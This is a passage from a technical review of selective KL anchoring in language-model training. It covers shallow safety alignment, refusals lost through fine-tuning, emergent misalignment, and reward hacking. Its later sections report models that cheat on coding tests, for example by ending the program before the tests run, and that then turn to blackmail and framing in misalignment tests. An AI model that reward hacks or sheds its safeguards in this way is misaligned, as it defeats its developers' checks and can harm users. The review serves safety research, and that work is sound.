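| Llama-3-8B | 40.5 / 20.1 | 63.1 / 12.1 | 69.2 / 6.5 | 25.1 / 27.3 |

On helpfulness prompts, the penalty weakened both Llama models and slightly improved the other two. On harmlessness prompts, it made all four opponents much stronger. The comparison is indirect and doesn't show whether the models without a penalty had become too compliant or too cautious. Still, it suggests that loosening the anchor everywhere can do little harm on ordinary requests but a great deal on safety-related ones.

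Miao and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with a penalty for moving away from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's representation. With InfoRM as the reward model in both cases, the new penalty beat KL on helpfulness by 57.0% to 13.0% for Llama-2, 50.7% to 15.9% for Mistral and 51.2% to 17.0% for Qwen. On harmlessness, it led by only four to six points. A selective penalty can therefore keep most of KL's protection on these prompts while restricting the model less elsewhere. But GPT-4 was used both to identify hacked responses and to judge the results, so neither check would catch an exploit that GPT-4 misses.

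## Anchors that vary from token to token

The methods so far give a whole response one anchor strength. But a language model writes a response one token at a time, and the KL divergence splits the same way. If πt is the policy's distribution over the next token at position t, and πref,t is the reference's, then

KL( π ‖ πref ) = E[ Σt KL( πt ‖ πref,t ) ],

where the average is over the policy's own responses. A small total can therefore hide a large change at one token. Suppose a reference refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and the first token settles whether it refuses. A policy that refuses only half the time, but continues either opening exactly as the reference would, is just 1.6 nats away. The KL targets that Ziegler and colleagues set for whole responses were 6 and 10 nats.

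Some researchers loosen the anchor at such decisive tokens so that the model can learn a better choice, while others tighten it because a wrong reward does the most damage there.

### Loosening the anchor where the starting model is unsure

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weight each token's penalty by how certain the starting model was at that point. Their prioritized KL penalty is

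β · E[ J(s)^k · log( π(a|s)/πref(a|s) ) ], with J(s) = (Hmax − H(s))/Hmax.

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, H(s) is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, and Hmax is the highest entropy possible. J is 1 if the reference puts all its probability on one token and 0 if it gives every token equal probability. The exponent k sets how quickly the anchor weakens as certainty falls.

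Vassoyan and colleagues tested their method on an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that adds numbers by writing out each step. The model first learned from worked examples with up to 7 digits, then trained by reinforcement learning on 8 digits. Before the reinforcement learning, it solved 69% of additions with one 8-digit number and 49% of those with two. Most failures started at what they call critical tokens, where the model is unusually uncertain and a mistake ruins the answer. For example, after copying seven digits into a list, the model has to write a comma and continue, but it tends to close the bracket instead.

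At critical tokens, the starting model's certainty was about 0.13 lower than its average elsewhere, which was close to 1. With the chosen exponent, k = 150, a certainty of 0.87 gives a weight of about one billionth, which in effect removes the anchor at those tokens. A token with a certainty of 0.9999 keeps 98% of the anchor's weight.

Accuracy rose clearly higher with the prioritized penalty than with the standard one. The probability of the right choice at two critical tokens also rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it kept falling back toward its starting level. In a further test with nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 gave only a slight advantage, with wide error margins. Performance collapsed at an exponent of 10,000, which leaves only 37% of the anchor even at a certainty of 0.9999.

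The standard penalty may also have been too strong. Its coefficient was 5, and the reward for a correct answer was 1. If the training code scales the two as the usual objective does, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only e^(1/5), or 1.22. That would raise a 69% success rate to 73%. Vassoyan and colleagues don't report a run with a weaker uniform penalty, which might have produced much of the same gain.

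The reward in this experiment was exact because a program checked the sum. A wrong choice at a critical token earned nothing, so removing the anchor there could only help the model explore. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about reward hacking. Vassoyan and colleagues point out that their penalty doesn't address overconfidence. If the starting model is certain but wrong, the rule keeps the anchor at full strength, which holds the model to its mistake.

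Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Their method, Archer, ranks the tokens within each response by entropy. Tokens above a threshold, such as the 80th percentile, get a weaker KL penalty and a wider clipping range, on the view that high-entropy tokens mostly carry reasoning steps and low-entropy ones carry facts or the ends of words. The team reports that Archer outperformed GRPO in mathematics and coding. Training collapsed without the KL penalty, and a uniform penalty slowed learning and lowered the final score.

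Archer's threshold is relative, so it loosens the anchor on a fifth of every response, even when the model is sure of nearly every word. The reward again comes from a checking program. For the coding tasks, Liu and colleagues favored problem sets with extensive tests, because wrong programs can pass a weak set.

High entropy doesn't guarantee that a token is worth exploring, even with a reliable reward. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that high entropy mainly reflects uncertainty, not a valuable direction. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that GRPO steadily suppresses rare but useful tokens such as "wait", which can start a new line of reasoning. The paper adds a KL term to protect those tokens. This penalty preserves exploration instead of blocking it, but it pulls toward a cleaned-up proxy distribution, not the original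 model.

### Tightening the anchor on important tokens

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, argue for more restraint at important tokens. Their loss replaces each log-ratio in DPO with a weighted sum:

log( π(y|x)/πref(y|x) ) → |y| · Σt at · log( πt/πref,t )

Here |y| is the response's length, π_t and π_ref,t are the probabilities of the token actually written, and the weights a_t sum to 1. Equal weights give ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues get the weights by prompting the reference model to judge which of the two responses is better, then measuring the attention from its one-word verdict to each token. They do this with the responses in both orders and average the results. The most heavily weighted tokens include "True", "No" and "doesn".

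The same weights multiply the KL penalty in the matching reinforcement learning objective. Huang and colleagues place tight limits on the most critical tokens because these tokens dominate the implied reward, which makes them "highly susceptible to reward hacking and over-optimization". They acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that the model should change these tokens only when the expected reward justifies the risk.

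However, the weights also multiply the gradient, as Huang and colleagues note in an appendix. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If each token's log-probability moves in proportion to its gradient, a token with weight wt = |y|·at has moved by

(z/β) · wt / Σ w²

when the loss reaches a given level of fit z. For the chosen responses in their Llama-3 Base data, the average length is 269 tokens, the largest weight is about 33 times the mean, and the average of w² is about 24. The most important token then moves about 1.4 times as far as under DPO at the same β, and a token of average weight moves only a twenty-fourth as far. In practice, then, the loss may mostly restrain the unimportant tokens. It would still concentrate learning on the important ones, much as the prioritized penalty does.

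Huang and colleagues compared the method, AttentionPO, with others on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o-mini. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10.

| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base, DPO | 22.9 | 17.7 | 6.54 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Base, SimPO | 32.3 | 29.1 | 6.13 | 47.0 |
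| Llama-3-8B Base, AttentionPO | 21.6 | 20.2 | 6.52 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, SimPO | 56.8 | 47.7 | 6.51 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, AttentionPO | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

AttentionPO has the best average rank among 13 training methods on both models, but it beats DPO on only five of these eight scores. The experiments don't measure overoptimization. Testing that claim would require measuring true reward at several distances from the reference, or at least the KL at heavily weighted tokens.

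Language models tend to pay a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is, so Huang and colleagues reset its weight to the average. They justify this by noting that opening tokens are usually unimportant starting phrases. This matters for safety because the opening may be the most important part of a refusal.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had changed chat models' behavior mainly in the first few tokens of a response. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the same requests. When the researchers started its responses with a short refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the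 wording. Safety training only had to teach the model to start a refusal, because the base model could already continue one.

This makes refusals easy to lose by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmless dialogue summaries, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% within ten training steps. They suggest that chat models assign very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new data starts directly with the answer. The mismatch produces large gradients on the opening tokens, which may also disrupt refusals.

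Their remedy is a fine-tuning loss that limits change separately at each position:

loss = −Σt (2/βt) · log σ( βt · log( πt/πaligned,t ) )

Each token's gradient starts out the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once the token's log-probability has risen by m, its gradient is multiplied by a weight of 2σ(−βt·m). βt is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that, so a rise of 2 nats cuts the weight to 0.04 on tokens two to five but only to 0.90 on later ones.

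The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first two columns are rates of harmful answers after fine-tuning on two kinds of data, and the third is accuracy on math problems after fine-tuning on math.

| Constraint | After harmful examples | After harmless summaries | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 23.4% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 on every token | 86.2% | 3.9% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 on every token | 7.2% | 3.5% | 34.8% |
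| β = 2 on every token | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 3.2% | 37.4% |

When the data contains harmful examples, concentrating the constraint on the opening gives a better trade-off than applying a medium constraint everywhere. A weak uniform constraint protects refusals almost as well as the concentrated one if the data is harmless. The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which may explain part of the result on harmless data. Qi and colleagues nevertheless credit most of the overall safety gain to the loss.

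Later studies mostly confirm the diagnosis. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, also finds that safety training changes early positions most and leaves later ones close to the base model. But the pattern depends on how the model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of training suppresses unsafe text much further into a response. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), models learn to assess a request before deciding how to answer, and the difference between the aligned and unaligned models peaks near the decision. A constraint on the first five tokens would leave most of either safeguard unprotected.

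Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose which tokens to protect by identity instead of position. They compare an aligned model with its base model on harmful requests and take the 50 vocabulary items that gained the most probability from safety training, among them "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, their method, PACT, applies a KL penalty only to these tokens.

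They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math with 10% harmful data mixed in. Without a constraint, the model reached 81.7% accuracy and gave harmful answers to 94.5% of the requests in a safety benchmark. With PACT, accuracy was 80.9% and the harmful-answer rate was 29.5%. With Qi and colleagues' constraint, accuracy fell to 56.0% and the harmful-answer rate was 80.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, their constraint did not reduce accuracy, but the harmful-answer rate was still 78.5%, so settings that worked on Llama-2 don't transfer reliably.

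The choice of tokens explains only part of PACT's success. On a news classification task, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left a harmful-answer rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference signal. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference predicts each token from the harmful text so far, which makes it less likely to refuse. If it would continue the harmful answer, an anchor late in the response protects little. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in predictions the reference makes without the user's prompt, which are less affected by this problem.

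### Selective anchoring for shorter reasoning

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, remove the anchor from some tokens to stop models from writing needlessly long chains of reasoning. They treat stretches of a response as its core if the model gave their tokens a high probability compared with the rest. Core tokens always keep the normal KL penalty. If a correct response exceeds a length limit, its other tokens lose the penalty, and an added term makes them less likely. Incorrect responses get the ordinary GRPO update.

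On four math benchmarks, this cut Qwen3-8B's average response from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR model, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 56.1%. The tests stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, so shorter reasoning also helped models finish before the limit. A fairer comparison is with ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. Both methods reached 42.3% accuracy, but GRPO used 4,461 tokens and this method used 2,023. The experiments don't separate the effect of removing the anchor from that of the added pressure against long responses.

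Here low confidence marks text to discard, whereas Vassoyan and colleagues treat it as marking a decision to explore. Either interpretation can be right. In one response that Zeng and colleagues examined, an early "Wait" had above-average confidence and led the model to find a mistake. A later "Wait" had very low confidence and led the model to spend 700 tokens rechecking a step it had already confirmed. They warn that useful self-corrections can also have low confidence, that repeated errors can be highly predictable, and that the link between confidence and correctness can reverse after a different kind of training.

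### Ignorance or a learned safeguard

The prioritized penalty usually protects a clear refusal, because the starting model is confident in it, but protects refusals of borderline requests less. The table shows how much of the anchor remains at the first token if the starting model chooses between one refusing token and one complying token, with a vocabulary of 32,000. Vassoyan and colleagues expect the best exponent to differ between tasks, so the table includes exponents at both ends of a plausible range.

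| Starting model refuses | Anchor left, k = 10 | Anchor left, k = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 99% | 89% |
| 99% | 95% | 44% |
| 90% | 73% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.003% |

In the addition task, the model was uncertain about the eighth digit because it had never seen one. On a borderline request, it may be uncertain because safety training has made it less likely to do something it would otherwise do. The entropy can be the same in both cases. PACT treats this kind of uncertainty in the opposite way. It relies more on the safer reference signal when a model spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the refusal is weakening.

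Whether loosening the anchor helps or harms depends on whether the reward is right. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful request half the time, and a flawed reward model scores compliance one point too high. The optimal policy under a uniform anchor with β = 1 would still refuse 27% of the time, but under the prioritized penalty with k = 150 it would almost never refuse. If the score were right and refusing were the mistake, the same loosening would be an improvement, as it was for the eighth digit.

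Comparing the starting model with its base model could help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If safety training raised the probability of refusing at an uncertain token, the uncertainty is probably a safeguard, and the anchor should stay. The two models would not differ in this way on an unfamiliar sum. Wang and colleagues already use this comparison to choose their 50 tokens, but the prioritized penalty depends only on the starting model's entropy, so it can't distinguish the two kinds.

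## Whether change on a few examples spreads to other behavior

All examples update the same weights, so loosening the anchor on some can change the model's behavior on others, including prompts that never appear in training. The main experiments on this spillover either used one anchor strength for all examples or changed something other than the anchor, so they provide only indirect evidence about per-example anchoring.

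### How one update moves other responses

Let g be the gradient of a pair's policy margin, which is the direction in weight space that raises the margin fastest. Let g′ be the same gradient for some other behavior, such as the log-probability of refusing a particular request. A DPO step on the pair with learning rate α then changes the other behavior by about

α · β · σ( −β(Δθ − Δref) ) · (g · g′).

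The last factor, the overlap of the two gradients, can be positive, negative or close to zero. The anchor changes only the factors before it, so a rule that makes a pair's update larger also increases that pair's side effects.

This can reverse the direction of a side effect. Suppose a dataset contains no refusals, but 70% of its pairs agree with the reference and have an overlap of +1 with refusing harmful requests. The other 30% disagree by 50 nats and have an overlap of −2. With the starting weights from the earlier wrong-label example, the net push on refusals is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 under DPO, but 0.35 − 0.59 = −0.24 under Hybrid-DPO at β = 0.1, which weakens refusals.

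For a model's output layer, the overlap between two token predictions is the similarity of their prediction errors multiplied by the similarity of their hidden embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent the text so far. Updates should therefore spread most between texts that the model represents in similar ways.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, leads it to misbehave on unrelated prompts. They measured how far each of 822 chat prompts lay from the center of the training prompts in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that center. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset,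 compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

This evidence supports the gradient account only indirectly, because the measurements were of activations rather than gradients, were averaged over small groups of prompts, and came from the best layer for each model. In three of the four datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer.

A KL penalty on training prompts can also miss changes in behavior on other prompts. For a small weight change δ, the KL at prompt x is about ½ · δᵀF(x)δ, where the matrix F(x) describes how sensitive the model's output at x is to each direction of change. The penalty includes F(x) only for training prompts, so a weight change that affects other prompts but leaves the training outputs alone adds nothing to the penalty. If the change also affects outputs on training prompts, the penalty restrains its effects on all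 prompts.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear example of unwanted spread, called likelihood displacement. DPO widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses while lowering the probability of the chosen one. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse.

Training on a single prompt with one-word answers can affect answers outside the training pair. When Razin and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

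Their explanation uses the vectors with which the model scores each possible next token. Training on a one-token pair changes each token's score in proportion to how well its vector aligns with the chosen vector minus the rejected one. In a simplified example with one-dimensional vectors, "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is +0.5, so a step of size one changes the three scores by +0.5, −0.5 and −0.75. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

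For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With C for the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and R for the same sum along the rejected one,

CHES = C · R − C · C.

A high score means that lowering the probability of the rejected response also tends to lower that of the chosen one. To test the score, researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and trained on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception. Two simpler measures, one based on shared wording and one on the final embedding, did not predict the losses.

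They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and refusals counted as better than compliance. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of pairs. In those pairs, a reward model chose the preferred response. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

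Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, as did training on pairs of two compliant answers. The similarity within pairs therefore seems to matter more than their content.

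The standard DPO anchor was on for every pair in these runs, so keeping it on doesn't prevent displacement. Hybrid-DPO could make displacement worse, since it changes the strength of a pair's push on the model but not its direction. A disagreed pair of two refusals would start with up to twice the push. On ordinary data, though, the clip may strengthen many pairs that cause little displacement. Pairs with high unadjusted CHES scores often have a longer rejected response, while the reference's total log-probability tends to disagree with labels that favor the longer response.

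In a later paper, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues deliberately removed refusals in one narrow domain and found that this could cause emergent misalignment elsewhere.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a uniform KL penalty can contain the spread. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, with the penalty computed on those same examples. They then measured misaligned answers both to general questions and to new questions in the training domain. Averaging their results over the four datasets gives:

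| Anchor strength β | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The penalty affected behavior on prompts outside the training data. At β = 0.03, it cut broad misalignment by 43%, while the narrow behavior fell by only 4%. This suggests that the broad change also altered the model's outputs on the training prompts, where the penalty could limit it. At β = 0.1, broad misalignment fell by 91%, but the model learned only about half as much of the narrow behavior. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset.

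To measure how much the penalty hurts performance on harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues also trained models on arithmetic and on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. One set of algebra problems swapped the meanings of the operators, so that a plus sign, for example, meant multiplication. The table shows accuracy with β = 0.1.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
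|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual operators | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra, swapped operators (three versions) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| GSM8K, reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The penalty completely blocked learning on the swapped operators, where the right answers contradict those the reference model tends to give. It did no harm on the Faroese questions. On GSM8K, accuracy fell further as the penalty grew stronger, to 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1.

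A looser anchor makes sense for the swapped operators. But the harmful medical answers also contradict a well-aligned reference, so a rule based on disagreement would tend to loosen the anchor in both cases. These results suggest that loosening it on harmful examples could cause damage well beyond them. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. Rules that switch the anchor off on some examples may carry the same risk, although neither group mixed anchored and unanchored examples in one run.

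Training directly on other prompts worked better than the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary conversations into the training data. They chose conversations where misaligned models gave the good answers low probability, and removed refusals. Broad misalignment fell by about 94% on average, and the model still learned the narrow behavior and the swapped operators. A developer who loosens the anchor on some pairs could add such data to protect behavior elsewhere, but none of these experiments combined the two.

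The size of the underlying effect is also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and evaluations. Li and colleagues likewise found that writing the same harmful content as code instead of advice halved the rate of broad misalignment.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Bad updates can come from harmful answers in a dataset or from successful exploits in reinforcement learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests run. Within 24 training steps, many runs were cheating almost every time. As these runs learned to cheat, they also misbehaved more on tests of wider misbehavior, including blackmail and framing a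 colleague. Runs that never learned to cheat did not show this increase.

An instruction can largely prevent this spread. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never had. Models that were first taught the same idea through 56,000 synthetic documents spoke well of reward hacking when asked, but after learning to hack they were more misaligned than models without the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). The spread therefore depends on the context in which a model learns an exploit, which a signal such as advantage doesn't capture. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no benefit from the instruction in a replication with other models, so it may not help in general.

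Trained behavior also spread in other experiments, though not always. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its o3-mini model for incorrect answers and insecure code, and found broad misalignment, especially in a version without refusal training. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on supervised examples of low-stakes cheating. The models learned new kinds of reward hacking, but only some became misaligned in other ways.

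Very few examples may be enough to start a change that spreads to other behavior. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to reward hack when 1% of their fine-tuning data was contaminated with reward hacking. Later reinforcement learning amplified the hacking and spread it to other domains.

These experiments compared prompts, data and rewards but did not compare anchors. They still matter for ADRPO because it would leave successful exploits without an anchor. If those exploits spread to other behavior as they did in these experiments, counting exploits in the training tasks would miss some of the harm.

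### Keeping safety through later fine-tuning

Training can also weaken safeguards without any harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues found with harmless summaries. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral and several Qwen models for safety, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. As the models moved away from their safety-trained versions, both safety and helpfulness scores fell, though less in larger models. The KL stayed below 0.3 nats per token in most settings, and helpfulness nearly collapsed around that value, which adds up to 60 nats over a 200-token response.

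The paper's remedy changes the safety training itself, so that its results survive whatever fine-tuning comes later. The method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), asks how low the reward could fall if someone moved the policy by a limited KL in the worst direction. The worst nearby policy is the current one tilted toward low rewards, π · e^(−r/λ) up to normalization. This is the tilted-reference formula with the sign of the reward reversed. FRPO therefore replaces the average reward with

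−λ · log E[ e^(−r/λ) ],

where a smaller λ gives more weight to bad responses. Suppose one policy always earns 0.9, and another earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Their averages are equal, but at λ = 0.2 the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. The second already produces bad responses that later training could make common.

FRPO preserved refusals better than ordinary GRPO after fine-tuning on GSM8K or on general instructions, while the models learned the new tasks about equally well. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested whether FRPO preserves math skills. After further training on code, a GRPO-trained model's accuracy on a math benchmark fell from 73.0% to 42.3%. With FRPO at the best λ, it fell only to 64.5%, and coding accuracy was almost the same. The result depended on λ, and the other values left math accuracy between 44.5% and 63.1%.

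FRPO limits the average KL over prompts, so later training can still change behavior on some prompts a great deal. It also shows that, within the range that kept the models helpful, a weaker anchor during safety training made safety hold up better later. The anchor's reference was the model before safety training, so staying close to it limited how robust the new safeguards could become.

### When reinforcement learning moves a model only a little

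Evidence also suggests that spillover is often small in reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot earlier tasks. On-policy training, which uses the model's own current samples, matched the performance of supervised fine-tuning with less KL and less forgetting. SimPO, which learns from fixed preference pairs, also moved further from the original model than on-policy training did. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers did about as well as GRPO, so the advantage seems to come from using the model's own samples rather than from penalizing wrong answers.

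Training on a model's own samples can require less change from the reference than imitating a particular solution. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, the nearest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of −ln p nats from the reference, or about 1.4 nats when p is 1/4. A policy that always writes one particular solution, which the reference would write with probability e^(−50), has a KL divergence of 50 nats.

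*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Its related explanation is that reinforcement learning can shift probability toward a new behavior without disturbing others, provided the original model already has several distinct modes of behavior. In a simplified model with only one mode, supervised training could cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

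This evidence is reassuring for selective anchors in on-policy training, such as ADRPO and GARDO. It applies much less to Hybrid-DPO and ε-DPO, which train on fixed pairs. Generating those pairs with the starting model is not enough to make the evidence apply, since Razin and colleagues did that in the refusal experiment. The reassurance is limited even for on-policy training, because a small KL can still allow a harmful change and the coding runs by Jose and Stastny were on-policy.

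The penalty in many of these training runs may also be weaker than its stated β implies. GRPO usually estimates the KL from sampled tokens and adds the estimate directly to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that this gives a biased gradient, even though the KL estimate itself is unbiased. For each next token, the expected gradient is that of a KL averaged over the reference's choices instead of the policy's. If a policy gives 10% probability to a token that the reference would choose once in 22,000 times, this gradient pushes the token's probability down about seven times less strongly than the intended penalty would.

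Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with different versions of the KL penalty. Versions with unbiased gradients led to better results on mathematics and on college-level science questions outside the training task. Any method that adjusts β by example on top of GRPO's usual KL term keeps that term's gradient bias, so even samples at full anchor strength may have less protection against new behavior than one would expect from the objective.
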